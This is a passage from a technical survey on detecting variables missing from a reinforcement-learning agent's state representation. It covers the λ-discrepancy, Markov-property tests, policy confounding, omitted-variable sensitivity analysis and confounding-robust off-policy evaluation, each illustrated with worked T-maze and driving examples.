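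A missing feature can look like noise because the model explains behaviour only through a goal and randomness, so it attributes whatever no candidate goal can express to randomness. A feature the model does include can also look missing. Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot's model already included distance from the table. The mathematically best movement lowers the cup to the table at once, but most people lowered it gradually. Single demonstrations therefore looked noisy, and the robot identified the goal clearly only after combining all 12 demonstrations.

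A missing feature can go undetected if it correlates with one the robot has. The robot had no feature for the cup's distance from a participant's body, so when participants kept the cup away from themselves, the robot usually had low confidence in every goal. But from a different starting position, some of their movements also stayed clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were trying to avoid it. Such accidental fits are more likely when the robot has more features. It then needs varied demonstrations, because each may fit some goal even when no single goal fits them all.

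## Checking whether the representation predicts its own future

An agent's past can reveal a variable missing from its representation. If adding the past to the current representation improves predictions of the agent's reward or next state, the representation is not Markov. This check requires only recordings of the agent at work, without a better-informed judge or a list of candidate variables.

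### Two estimates of the same value

The *value* of a situation is the total reward that the agent can expect from then on under its policy. A *Monte Carlo* estimate averages the totals that followed the situation in recorded runs. A *one-step* estimate instead adds the next reward to the estimated value of whatever comes next:

$$V_{\text{MC}}(z)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\dots\mid z_t=z\big],\qquad V_{1}(z)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_t+\gamma V_{1}(z_{t+1})\mid z_t=z\big]$$

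The one-step estimate assumes that the next representation, $z_{t+1}$, contains everything relevant about the past. If the representation is Markov, this is true, and the one-step and Monte Carlo estimates agree. Otherwise, the one-step estimate can lose information that the Monte Carlo estimate keeps by following each run to its end.

Allen and colleagues call the difference the *λ-discrepancy*. The number $\lambda$ sets the blend of the two methods, from 0 for the one-step estimate to 1 for Monte Carlo. With $Q^\lambda(z,a)$ for the estimated value of taking action $a$ first and then following the policy, the discrepancy is

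$$\Lambda=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(z,a)\sim\pi}\Big[\big(Q^{\lambda_1}(z,a)-Q^{\lambda_2}(z,a)\big)^2\Big]\Big)^{1/2}$$

In the T-maze with a single corridor, an agent without memory has only its current observation as its representation. At the junction, the agent goes up, towards the green goal, with probability $p$. We can ignore discounting and the step penalties because they lower both estimates equally.

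| Square | Monte Carlo | One-step |
|---|---|---|
| Start, green signal | $2p-1$ | 0 |
| Start, purple signal | $1-2p$ | 0 |
| Corridor and junction | 0 | 0 |

At the junction, green and purple runs look the same to the agent, and their average reward is 0. The one-step estimate propagates this 0 back along the corridor to both start squares. At $p=0.9$, the Monte Carlo values there are 0.8 and −0.8, so the two estimates differ by 0.8 at each start square. At $p=0.5$, the two estimates agree, although the agent still lacks the signal.

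Only the start squares show a gap. In a run of ten steps they make up a tenth of the data, so at $p=0.9$ the overall discrepancy is only $0.8/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.25. An investigator should therefore look at the gap at each step as well as the average.

### When the gap can vanish

Allen and colleagues prove that if at least one policy shows a gap in a given environment, almost every policy does. The exceptions have measure zero, so a policy drawn at random has no chance of being one. The T-maze agent with $p=0.5$ is an exception, and any small change to $p$ brings the gap back. However, the theorem guarantees only that the gap exists, not that it is large enough to measure easily. At $p=0.51$ the gap is 0.02, and since each run scores +1 or −1, measuring it with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 10,000 runs from one start square.

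The theorem does not cover environments in which no policy shows a gap. Some of these are harmless by the Markov standard, because the hidden states that look alike always occur in the same proportions. For example, to an agent with a grey camera, the T-maze is equivalent to a maze in which a coin toss at the goal decides the reward.

In other environments the gap vanishes even though memory would help. In Parity Check, an environment constructed by Allen and colleagues, the agent sees red or blue, then pink or cyan, and should go up only if the colours match (red with pink, or blue with cyan). Neither colour alone predicts which way is better, so every observation has an average value of 0 under every policy. Adding one bit of memory with randomly chosen rules almost always made a gap appear. Such cases seem to be rare, and slight changes to the environment also bring the gap back.

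### Training against the gap

Poor value estimates can also misdirect learning. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) exactly solves a control problem in which the best available policy performs only 10.4 percent worse than a controller that sees the full state. Standard training ends up far from that policy because the value estimates don't correctly account for variation caused by the hidden part of the state. Looking further ahead before relying on those estimates removes the problem.

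Allen and colleagues use the gap itself as a training signal. Their agent has a recurrent network, which updates its memory at each step, and two value networks that read this memory with different settings of $\lambda$. An extra loss penalises disagreement:

$$L_\Lambda=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\big(V^{\lambda_1}(z_t)-V^{\lambda_2}(z_t)\big)^2\Big]$$

They tested it on the guessing game Battleship, a version of PacMan with short-range sensors, and two sizes of RockSample, in which a rover has to find valuable rocks with unreliable sensors. On all four, over 30 runs each, the agent with the extra loss learned faster and had significantly better final scores than the same recurrent agent without it. In the larger RockSample, agents without the loss learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved. In PacMan, the researchers could also use the agent's memory to reconstruct which dots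 it had eaten, and the reconstruction was better with the extra loss.

Having two value networks does not explain the gain, because agents with both networks but no penalty never performed best in the search over settings. The best settings of $\lambda$ were close to 0 or 1, and the T-maze suggests why. In a run of ten steps, a $\lambda$ of 0.9 shrinks the value at the green start from 0.8 to about 0.31, so comparing that value with the one at $\lambda = 0$ or $\lambda = 1$ reveals only part of the difference between those two extremes.

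A small gap does not prove that the memory is good, because a network can close the gap either by remembering the colour until the junction or by ignoring it from the start, which makes both estimates 0. During training, the ordinary rewards and value losses discourage the second solution, but nothing does so when the gap is only used to check a finished agent.

### Testing the Markov property directly

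Value estimates compress the future into a single number. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, test the whole prediction instead. Their null hypothesis is that the next observation does not depend on earlier observations and actions, given the current ones. They include the reward in the next observation. The test has four steps:

1. Train a forward model to predict the next observation from the current observation and action, and a backward model to recover the previous observation and action from the current ones.
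2. Take two moments in a run, and compute what the forward model fails to predict about the later one and what the backward model fails to recover about the earlier one.
3. Multiply the two errors and average the product over the data.
4. Repeat for many features of the observations and many distances in time, and reject the hypothesis if the largest average exceeds a threshold that simulation supplies.

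Let $x_t$ be the observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$ together, and let $g$ and $h$ be any two features. For a Markov process, and for every distance $q\ge2$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(o_{t+q})-\mathbb{E}[g(o_{t+q})\mid x_{t+q-1}]\big)\big(h(x_t)-\mathbb{E}[h(x_t)\mid x_{t+1}]\big)\Big]=0$$

The average is still zero if only one of the two models is correct, so the test tolerates some error in both.

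This test can detect the missing signal even when the T-maze agent turns at random. Let $h$ be +1 for a green start and −1 for a purple one. Let $g$ be +1 if the agent wins at the green goal or loses at the purple one, and −1 otherwise. Neither model has access to the colour, so both predict 0, and their errors are $h$ and $g$ themselves. Since $g$ always equals $h$, the average product of the errors is 1 for every $p$, including 0.5.

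The test has to compare moments that are far enough apart. In their experiments, Shi and colleagues compared moments up to ten steps apart, which would miss the signal in a longer corridor. Shi (2025) adds in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* that some violations leave every such average at zero, so the test cannot detect them.

The test also assumes that the agent chooses its actions using only the current state. An agent with memory violates this assumption if the investigator tests its raw observations. Testing the complete hidden state from which it computes its actions avoids the problem, though hidden states are much larger than the observations in these experiments.

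### Choosing how much history to keep

An investigator can use the test to decide how many past observations an agent needs. They start with the current observation and add one earlier step at a time until the test no longer rejects. If it still rejects with a long history, it may be that no fixed window is long enough.

Shi and colleagues applied this to eight weeks of hourly records from six people with type 1 diabetes. The observations were blood glucose, carbohydrates and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. Shi repeats the analysis alongside a newer version of the test, which Zhou, Shi and colleagues developed in 2023. The estimated return measures how well a policy learned from some patients would control glucose in the others, and its best possible value is 0.

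| Hours of history | p-value, 2020 test | p-value, 2023 test | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −90.82 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.010 | −57.53 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.030 | −63.77 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.240 | −52.57 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.243 | −56.23 |

At the usual 5 percent level, both tests select four hours, which also has the best estimated return of the ten lengths tried. But this choice is somewhat uncertain. At a 10 percent level, the 2020 test would keep rejecting until ten hours, though Shi notes that this test sometimes raises too many false alarms. Most of the improvement in return comes from adding the second hour. Eight hours has a return of −54.85, almost as good as four, and all the returns are estimated from recordings of six people.

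In the Tiger problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and each time the agent listens, it hears the correct side with 70 percent probability. No fixed window of past steps is enough, because every extra listen adds information. In simulations at a 10 percent significance level, the test rejected windows of one to ten steps well over half the time in almost all cases. When Shi and colleagues added the tiger's true position to the observations, false alarms stayed close to the intended rate.

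A simpler alternative is to measure how much history reduces prediction error. In *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore (2026) first predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. Two more models then predict the remaining error, one with two earlier steps and one without. The score is the fraction by which the earlier steps reduce the error, from 0 to 1. On CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, hiding the velocities raised the score for a trained agent from 0 to 0.42. Giving the policy two earlier observations then raised its reward from 43 to 500, matching its reward with the velocities visible.

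However, the score is unreliable. Mysore added noise with increasing temporal correlation to 16 combinations of task and training algorithm. The score rose as expected in seven, but it fell in eight because the first model had learned to predict the noise, leaving nothing for the second stage to detect.

For a representation with only a few discrete values, an even simpler check is to square the table of one-step transition probabilities and compare the result with the observed two-step probabilities, which should match if the process is Markov. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) reports that states decoded from reasoning models fit this rule better than shuffled sequences did. This supports treating the decoded states as a Markov process but does not show that they contain everything relevant, because a T-maze representation that holds only location would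 also pass.

### Why an agent's usual paths can pass every check

All these tests fail under policy confounding, in which an agent's own behaviour makes a needed variable redundant, if the recordings contain only the agent's usual paths. For example, an agent described by Suau and colleagues goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then relies on location alone. The upper route always ends at the green goal with a reward of +1, so both value estimates are 1. Past colours don't improve the prediction either, because the location already reveals them.

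Recordings from the maze with ice do not help on their own. The agent slips onto the other route every time, so the lower route beyond the ice now always follows a green signal. Location still reveals the signal's colour, although the colours are swapped between the routes. Both estimates are −1, so the representation passes the check even though the agent fails on every run.

The investigator needs data in which the same location follows different signals. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the runs have ice and the representation does not record which ones. The Markov test can then show that the earlier colour helps predict the reward. The λ-discrepancy still does not reveal the omission, because the maze is symmetric and both estimates equal $1-2f$ at either start square.

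Randomising the first move exposes the missing variable. In the version without ice, the agent now takes the unusual route with probability $\varepsilon$. After a green signal, going up always earns 1, but its one-step value is $1-2\varepsilon$ because a share $\varepsilon$ of the runs on the upper route began with purple. Going down earns −1 but has the same one-step value. Over first moves, the discrepancy is $2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}$, which is 0 for the habitual agent and 0.6 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Comparing the values of states instead of actions would not reveal this discrepancy, since both estimates average to $1-2\varepsilon$.

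The habitual policy is therefore an exception to the theorem. A random draw would almost never produce it, but training leads directly to it. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, explains that the examples in a training batch that share a representation may all come from the same underlying state, leaving no examples from other states to compare them with. Training on advantages, which measure each result against the average for its representation, gives more weight to rare departures from the habit. This helped in three simple environments, but it cannot help if no departures occur.

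Good performance is only as reassuring as the data used to measure it. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that an agent with low average regret across a set of prediction tasks must remember the distinctions that matter for those tasks. The T-maze agent has no regret on its usual routes, so the tasks would have to include unusual ones. Acting at random isn't a general solution. On CartPole without velocities, Mysore measured a score of only 0.002 under random actions. It makes sense to combine the agent's normal runs with runs that depart from them at different points.

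### From a gap to a missing variable

After a failed check, an investigator can narrow down which variable is missing by adding a candidate to the representation and repeating the check. If the representation then passes, the candidate accounts for what was missing, but other variables correlated with it might too.

The missing variable may still be irrelevant to the decision, like the lamp that announces a bonus. Meng and colleagues give a sufficient condition for relevance. Suppose that, given what the agent knows, one action is best by at least $\Delta_1$ with probability $p_1$, and another is best by at least $\Delta_2$ with probability $p_2$. The agent must then lose, on average, at least $\min(p_1\Delta_1,\,p_2\Delta_2)$ compared with one that sees the full state. For the T-maze signal, this bound is ½·2 = 1, which equals the true loss. The lamp does not meet the condition. Checking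 the condition requires knowing the hidden states and the value of each action in them.

### Fitting values to a frozen hidden state

To check a finished agent, an investigator could freeze its network and fit two new value functions to its hidden states. Allen and colleagues trained the memory and the value networks together, so their experiments do not show how well this would work. For the four T-maze agents that always turn towards green, accurate estimates would give these values at the start after a green and a purple signal:

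| Case | Monte Carlo | One-step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unobserved | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Discarded | +1, −1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Unused | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | 0 |
| Overridden | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | 0 |

The check would detect only the discarded signal, and only because the hidden state held the colour at first and lost it later.

The two functions should estimate the values of actions, share the same design and data, and be trained without changing the agent's weights. They also need enough capacity and training, because the theorems concern exact values, and two poorly fitted functions can disagree even when the representation is Markov. Refitting each function from several random starts would show how much disagreement comes from the fitting alone. As a second comparison, the procedure could be repeated with the full history added to the hidden state, which should remove any gap due to missing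 information.

The recordings need rewards and should come from the policy under test, including any random moves the investigator adds. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes what can go wrong if the agent that collected the data used information that the fitted state lacks. In the T-maze, suppose the recordings come from an agent that remembers the signal and always turns correctly. Every recorded turn earned 1, so a value function fitted without the colour assigns 1 to both turns, although an agent that could not remember the signal would average 0.

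## Omitted-variable sensitivity analysis

Records of good decisions can mislead a learner that lacks a variable the decision maker used. Statisticians call the resulting error *omitted variable bias*. They often cannot correct it, because nobody measured the variable, but they can use a *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how strong the variable would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Most of the methods come from economics and medicine, where researchers estimate the effect of a treatment from records of who received it.

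### How a weight absorbs a missing cause

Suppose an expert's action $Y$ depends on a variable $D$ that an imitator sees and on a variable $U$ that it does not see:

$$Y=\theta D+\gamma U+\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is noise unrelated to either variable. If $D$ and $U$ are correlated in the recordings, $D$ partly predicts $U$. We can write the best straight-line prediction as $U=c+\delta D+e$, where the error $e$ is uncorrelated with $D$. Substituting this into the first equation gives

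$$Y=\gamma c+(\theta+\gamma\delta)D+(\gamma e+\varepsilon)$$

An imitator that fits a straight line to $D$ alone therefore learns the weight $\theta_s=\theta+\gamma\delta$. The extra term $\gamma\delta$, called the omitted variable bias, is the effect of $U$ on the action multiplied by the slope of $U$ on $D$, so it is zero if $U$ does not affect the action or $D$ does not predict $U$.

Take a driver who brakes exactly when there is a pedestrian ahead, and an imitator that sees only the brake light. Let $D$ be 1 if the light is on, $U$ be 1 if there is a pedestrian, and $Y$ be 1 if the driver brakes, so that $\theta=0$ and $\gamma=1$. Suppose 100 recorded frames divide as follows:

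| | Pedestrian | No pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 18 | 2 |
| Light off | 2 | 78 |

A pedestrian appears in 90 percent of the frames with the light on and in 2.5 percent of those with it off, so $\delta$ is 0.875. The imitator gives the light a weight of 0.875, all of which is bias. It still predicts the driver's action correctly in 96 of the 100 frames. But when it drives by itself and a pedestrian steps out while the light is off, its score for braking is only 0.025.

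The networks in the brake-light experiments differed from this imitator because the pedestrian was visible in their images. A regression that saw both variables would recover the true weights in this example, because the four frames in which they disagree are enough to separate them. If they agreed in every frame, the data could not separate them at all. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, derive this for a robot that imitates a person. Let each row of a matrix $M$ hold the inputs in one frame, and let $W^*$ be the expert's weights. If some inputs are perfectly correlated, there is a nonzero $V$ with $MV=0$, and the weights

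$$\hat W=W^*+V$$

fit the demonstrations as well as the true ones. For the pedestrian and the light, in that order, $W^*$ is $(1,0)$ and $V$ can be $k(-1,1)$ for any number $k$. At $k=1$, the imitator uses only the light. In a new frame with a pedestrian and no light, the expert's braking score is 1 and the imitator's is $1-k$.

More demonstrations of the same kind do not help, because they fit every value of $k$ equally well. In Dai and colleagues' example, a coffee cup always stands next to a bowl during the demonstrations. A robot can then learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl, and if it does, it cannot make coffee once someone removes the bowl.

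Causal confusion and omitted variable bias thus arise from the same correlation between the light and the pedestrian. If the two varied independently in the demonstrations, the false weight on the light would disappear in both cases. However, only an imitator that sees the pedestrian would learn to brake for pedestrians.

### The general formula

Real policies and outcomes are rarely linear. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extend the formula to a wide class of effects that researchers estimate with flexible machine-learning models. They call the analysis without the omitted variable "short" and the analysis with it "long". If $X$ stands for any other recorded variables, the squared difference between the short estimate $\theta_s$ and the long one $\theta$ is exactly

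$$(\theta_s-\theta)^2=\rho^2\,C_Y^2\,C_D^2\,S^2$$

The analyst can calculate the scale $S$ from the recorded data. If $D$ has the same effect in every case, $S^2$ is the variance of the outcome that $D$ and $X$ leave unexplained, divided by the variance of $D$ that $X$ leaves unexplained. The possible bias is smaller when the recorded variables predict the outcome well, but larger when they predict $D$ well, because little variation in $D$ is then left from which to estimate its effect.

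$C_Y^2$ is the share of the unexplained variance in the outcome that $U$ would explain. It lies between 0 and 1.

$C_D^2$ measures how much $U$ would change the weights that turn outcomes into an estimated effect. For a binary treatment, a standard estimate weights each treated case by one over its probability of treatment, and each untreated case by minus one over its probability of no treatment. Knowing $U$ would change those probabilities. If $U$ accounts for a share $R_D^2$ of the variation in the long weights, then $C_D^2=R_D^2/(1-R_D^2)$, which grows without limit as $R_D^2$ approaches 1. In the constant-effect case, $R_D^2$ is the share of the remaining variance in $D$ that $U$ explains.

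Finally, $\rho$ is the correlation between the error that omitting $U$ causes in the predicted outcome and the error it causes in the weights. If $\rho$ is 0, there is no bias, however strong $U$ is. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an example in which $U$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, $D=U^2$ and $Y=\theta D+U$. $U$ explains all the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome, but $U$ and $U^2$ are uncorrelated, so $\rho$ is 0 and the short estimate is correct.

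We can check the formula on the 100 driving frames. The variance of the light is 0.16, and the variance in braking that the light leaves unexplained is 0.0375, so $S^2$ is 0.0375/0.16, or 0.234. The pedestrian explains all of that unexplained variance, so $C_Y^2$ is 1. It also explains 76.6 percent of the variance in the light, so $C_D^2$ is 3.27. The two errors are perfectly correlated. The product is 0.766, the square of 0.875.

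An analyst who did not know about the pedestrian would know only the estimate and $S$. To bound the bias, the analyst can set $C_Y^2$ and $\rho^2$ to 1, their largest possible value. An omitted variable would then have to explain at least 76.6 percent of the variance in the light to account for the whole estimate. The analyst always has to limit $R_D^2$, because the bound becomes infinite as $R_D^2$ approaches 1.

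### How strong could the omitted variable be?

The *robustness value*, which Cinelli and Hazlett introduced in 2020, is a single number for reporting such results. Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML*, explain it as the smallest limit on both $C_Y^2$ and $R_D^2$ that still allows an omitted variable to bring the estimate to zero. With $\rho^2$ at 1, it is the value of $R$ that solves

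$$\frac{R^2}{1-R}=\frac{\theta_s^2}{S^2}$$

For the brake light, the right-hand side is 3.27 and $R$ is 0.80. A variable that explains less than 80 percent of the remaining variation in both the braking and the light could not produce the estimate alone. The estimate is still entirely false, because the pedestrian explains 100 percent of the remaining variation in the braking and 77 percent of that in the light. Such strong causes are unusual in studies of customers or patients, but they should be common in recordings of an expert who acts consistently, since the true cause of each action then explains almost all of it. A robustness value that would be convincing in economics may therefore mean little for an imitator.

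*Benchmarking* makes the numbers easier to judge. The analyst leaves out a variable that the data do contain, measures how much explanatory power is lost, and considers whether the unseen variable could plausibly be stronger. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data modelled on a case at the travel company Booking.com. They estimate how many more bookings customers make in the next six months because they added a product such as a taxi transfer to a hotel booking. The estimated effect is 0.123 extra bookings, but loyal customers may both buy more extras and return more often, and nobody measured loyalty directly.

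The robustness value is 5.4 percent. As a benchmark, Bach and colleagues use the customers' membership variables, which resemble loyalty. These explain 11.0 percent of the remaining variation in later bookings but only 0.3 percent of the average odds of buying an extra. Because one figure is above the robustness value and the other is far below it, the robustness value alone does not show whether an omitted variable this strong could eliminate the effect. With both figures in the formula, the effect is at least 0.084, or 0.071 once sampling error is included. The true effect in the simulation is 0.070, so hidden loyalty biased the estimate slightly more than the benchmark allowed for, although the estimate had the right sign. In the actual case at the company, an omitted variable as strong as all the proxies for loyalty together could have reversed the sign, but the company's data scientists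 and domain experts judged that scenario implausible.

This last step requires judgement, which more data of the same kind cannot replace. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2026), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, point out that the data alone cannot refute even the assumption that the bias is zero. Without the pedestrian column, for example, the driving frames are equally consistent with a driver who really does watch the brake light and makes a mistake in 4 frames out of 100.

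Diegert and colleagues test measures that compare the strength of omitted variables with that of observed ones. They reason that if half of a long list of variables is hidden at random, a sensible measure of relative strength should be close to 1, and it should rise as more variables are hidden. The measure that economists use most, published by Oster in 2019, fails both requirements, and it can approach any number when the observed and hidden variables are correlated. Cinelli and Hazlett's measure meets both requirements.

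### When a representation is what omits the variable

In most applications, a variable is missing because nobody recorded it. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, study a case closer to that of an agent with a poor representation. They want to know how one feature of a text, such as internet slang, affects its readers when the rest of the text is held fixed. The full text is available, but no model can adjust for every wording, so they replace the rest of the text with a shorter representation and treat whatever it loses as an omitted variable. The representation can be counts of word categories or an *embedding*, the list of numbers that a language model computes from a passage.

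They write the bound with two quantities that they estimate from the data. The first, $\sigma$, is the typical error in predicting the reader's response from the feature and the representation. The second, $\nu$, is the typical size of the weights described above. If $\tau_s$ is the estimated effect and $\tau^*$ the true one,

$$|\tau_s-\tau^*|\le\sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

Suppose the estimated effect is 0.30, $\sigma$ is 1, $\nu$ is 2, and the analyst believes $C_Y$ is at most 0.3 and $C_D$ at most 0.4. The bias is then at most 1 × 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the true effect lies between 0.06 and 0.54.

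Lin and colleagues also report a robustness value, but they define it as $|\tau_s/(\sigma\nu)|$, which is 0.15 in this example. Omitted variables cannot reverse the sign of the effect as long as the product $C_YC_D$ is below this value, and here it is 0.12. Cinelli and Hazlett's definition gives a robustness value of about 14 percent for the same numbers, so readers have to check which definition a paper uses.

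A richer representation usually reduces $\sigma$, which Lin and colleagues call better *fidelity*. But it can also make the feature too easy to predict. If half of all texts with a given representation contain the feature, every weight has a size of 2. If 99 percent contain it, the few texts without it get a weight of 100, and the estimate depends heavily on them. This problem, called poor *overlap*, increases $\nu$. If the feature is this predictable for all texts, $\nu$ is about 10. A representation that cut $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.5 while raising $\nu$ from 2 to 10 would lower the robustness value in the example from 0.15 to 0.06.

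Their first experiment used Amazon reviews. They generated the number of "helpful" votes for each review from ten word categories plus noise, so they knew the true effect of each category. They then estimated the effect of one category while including two to nine of the others. As they included more, the estimates moved towards the true effect, fidelity improved and overlap got worse. The robustness value rose, so the gain in fidelity outweighed the loss in overlap.

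The second, harder experiment used Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide, and compared the results with those of a clinical trial. One large embedding, MPNet, had much worse overlap than any other representation. Compressing it to 200 numbers improved the overlap, left the fidelity about the same and moved the estimate into the trial's confidence interval. The highest robustness values came from seven facts that a language model extracted from each post and from SenteCon-Empath, a small set of interpretable categories. SenteCon-Empath also gave the estimate closest to the trial result.

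As a benchmark, Lin and colleagues removed relevant categories such as exercise from this representation. They also masked the drug names, body weights and words like "gain" and "loss" in the posts. Masking reduced explanatory power much more than removing any single category did, but even an omission that strong could not have changed the sign of the estimate. However, the confidence intervals of all the estimates included zero, so the sign was not statistically established even without considering omitted information. The estimate of $\nu^2$ was also negative for several representations, probably because of noise, since an average of squares cannot be negative.

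### Evaluating a policy from someone else's decisions

Before letting a new policy act, developers can use *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well the policy would perform from records of decisions that another policy or a person made. As with value functions fitted to another agent's recordings, the estimate is biased if the earlier decision maker used a variable that is not in the records.

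Suppose the records come from T-maze agents that remembered the signal but turned towards the matching goal only 60 percent of the time. A developer who does not have the signal's colour wants to evaluate a policy that always turns towards the green goal. The true average reward of that policy is 0. In the records, turns towards the green goal earned +1 60 percent of the time and −1 otherwise, an average of 0.2. The recorded average is higher because the agents turned towards the green goal more often when it was the right choice.

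To bound the error, the developer must assume a limit on how much the unseen variable influenced the recorded decisions. In the *marginal sensitivity model*, knowing the variable can change the odds of an action by at most a factor $\Lambda$. The agents' odds of turning towards the green goal were 1 overall, 1.5 after a green signal and 2/3 after a purple one, so $\Lambda$ is 1.5.

*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen et al., 2025) gives an explicit formula for the worst case. Its bound is *sharp*, meaning that no tighter bound is valid under the same assumption. If the recorded probability of an action is $e$, the lower bound weights the worst fraction $1/(1+\Lambda)$ of outcomes by $\Lambda-(\Lambda-1)e$ and the rest by $1/\Lambda+(1-1/\Lambda)e$. In the T-maze, the worst 40 percent of outcomes have a weight of 1.25 and the rest about 0.83.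 The lower bound is therefore −0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 0.83 = 0, which is the true value. The same method gives an upper bound of 0.33.

Training a policy to do well in the worst case makes it perform less well when little is hidden. In simulations by Hess and colleagues at $\Lambda=2$, the better of two ordinary methods improved on random treatment by 1.31, and theirs by 1.12. At $\Lambda=6$, the improvements were 0.18 and 0.89, and at $\Lambda=16$ they were 0.04 and 0.30. Their method was given the correct value of $\Lambda$ in these runs, which a developer would not know, but it also beat an ordinary method when given the wrong one. They then removed blood pressure and a selected group of patients from the data of a large stroke trial. Their method again found the best policy over a wide range of assumed $\Lambda$ values, but it did badly at very small ones.

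A limit on the odds is a stronger assumption than necessary for a single decision. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that $\Lambda$ can be unbounded for a variable that has little influence on average, and the bias in an average effect depends only on averages.

### Why long sequences are harder

An unseen variable can influence many decisions in a row, and its effects then compound. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, show this with an example in which the actions do nothing at all. A hidden coin toss decides whether a run ends with a reward of 1 or 0. At each step, the recorded decision maker picks action 1 somewhat more often if the coin came up 1. Suppose the probabilities are 60 and 40 percent. Standard off-policy evaluation, even with unlimited data, then gives these values:

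| Number of decisions | Estimated value of always picking 1 | Estimated value of never picking 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The true value is 0.5 in every cell. When the decision maker picked 1 ten times in a run, the coin was almost always on 1, so the odds of a reward in such runs are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1.

Namkoong and colleagues conclude that useful bounds generally can't be obtained if the hidden variable can affect every decision, so they assume that it affects only one known decision. Their example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Unrecorded conditions such as undiagnosed heart failure may influence whether doctors give antibiotics on arrival, while later treatment follows standard protocols and recorded measurements. In a simulation, they compared policies with and without initial antibiotics. They measured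 the hidden variable's influence by a stricter ratio, $\Gamma$, which compares the odds of an action under any two values of that variable. The true $\Gamma$ was 5. Their bounds showed that antibiotics were better as long as the assumed $\Gamma$ was below 5.6. A simpler bound, which multiplies or divides each outcome by $\Gamma$, showed this only up to 1.75.

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, reach a more optimistic result for decisions that continue indefinitely. They derive sharp bounds on the long-run average reward, assuming that past actions do not influence the hidden variable, which may be a fixed trait of each person or a fresh draw at every step. Without this assumption, they say, the bounds may have to be "exponentially conservative" in the number of steps. Computing the bounds exactly is practical only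 for small problems, so they use an approximation for larger ones.

In *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, Bruns-Smith (2022) traces much of the disagreement to whether the hidden variable persists. If it is drawn afresh at each step, the recorded states still form a Markov process and earlier steps give no information about it. If it persists, the whole history becomes informative, as it does for the coin. The lower bounds below are for four small test problems in which the hidden variable affects only the first decision. Namkoong and colleagues' bounds allow it to persist, while Bruns-Smith's do not.

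| Test problem | Value with nothing hidden | Lower bound if the variable may persist | Lower bound if it is a fresh draw each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0.519 | 0.044 | 0.254 |
| Graph | 0.701 | 0.028 | 0.399 |
| Discrete MC | −15.69 | −64.50 | −15.96 |
| Gridworld | −0.359 | −2.391 | −0.411 |

The two methods measure the hidden influence on different scales, which explains part of the gap. Using the same number on both scales favours the method of Namkoong and colleagues. In that comparison, its bounds improved on the first two problems but remained unusable on the last two.

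Even when the hidden variable is redrawn at each step, the bounds widen with the horizon, because the worst case at each step builds on the worst case for all later steps. Bruns-Smith calculated the bounds for 1 to 200 steps and found that the gap between the bound and the value with no hidden variable kept growing. These bounds become tight as the horizon grows, so the widening was not a flaw in the calculation.

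The variables that agents tend to miss are often difficult to analyse because they rarely change during a run. For example, the T-maze signal keeps its colour for the whole run, and a user's instruction usually stays the same until the task is finished.

### From patients and texts to an agent's hidden state

Published applications cover subjects such as retirement plans, customers, texts and patients, each with a defined effect and recorded outcomes. None analyses the hidden state of a trained policy. An investigator could adapt the method of Lin and colleagues by replacing the text representation with the hidden state $z$, the feature with the action, and the reader's response with the reward. The method would then bound the error in an action's estimated reward caused by information missing from $z$.

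The result depends on who chose the actions. If a better-informed expert chose them and the investigator computes $z$ by running the agent's network on the same observations, the bias can be large, as with the 60 percent agents. If the agent chose its own actions, it computed them from $z$, perhaps with some added randomness, so a variable missing from $z$ cannot have influenced the choice. $C_D$ is then 0 and there is no bias. For example, an agent that has lost the colour and turns towards the green goal on a random 90 percent of runs earns an average of 0 on those runs. This is the correct average for that turn, so the analysis would show no bias, although remembering the colour would raise the agent's expected reward by 1.

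The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the lamp that announces a bonus of 0.5 is lit on half of the runs, and the recorded agent ignores the colour but turns towards the green goal on 90 percent of the lit runs and 10 percent of the unlit ones. The average bonus is then 0.45 for turns towards the green goal and 0.05 for turns towards the purple one. An analysis that omits the lamp would show a false advantage of 0.40 for the green goal, although the lamp's value of information is zero. The size of an omitted-variable bias therefore does not show whether the variable matters to the decision.

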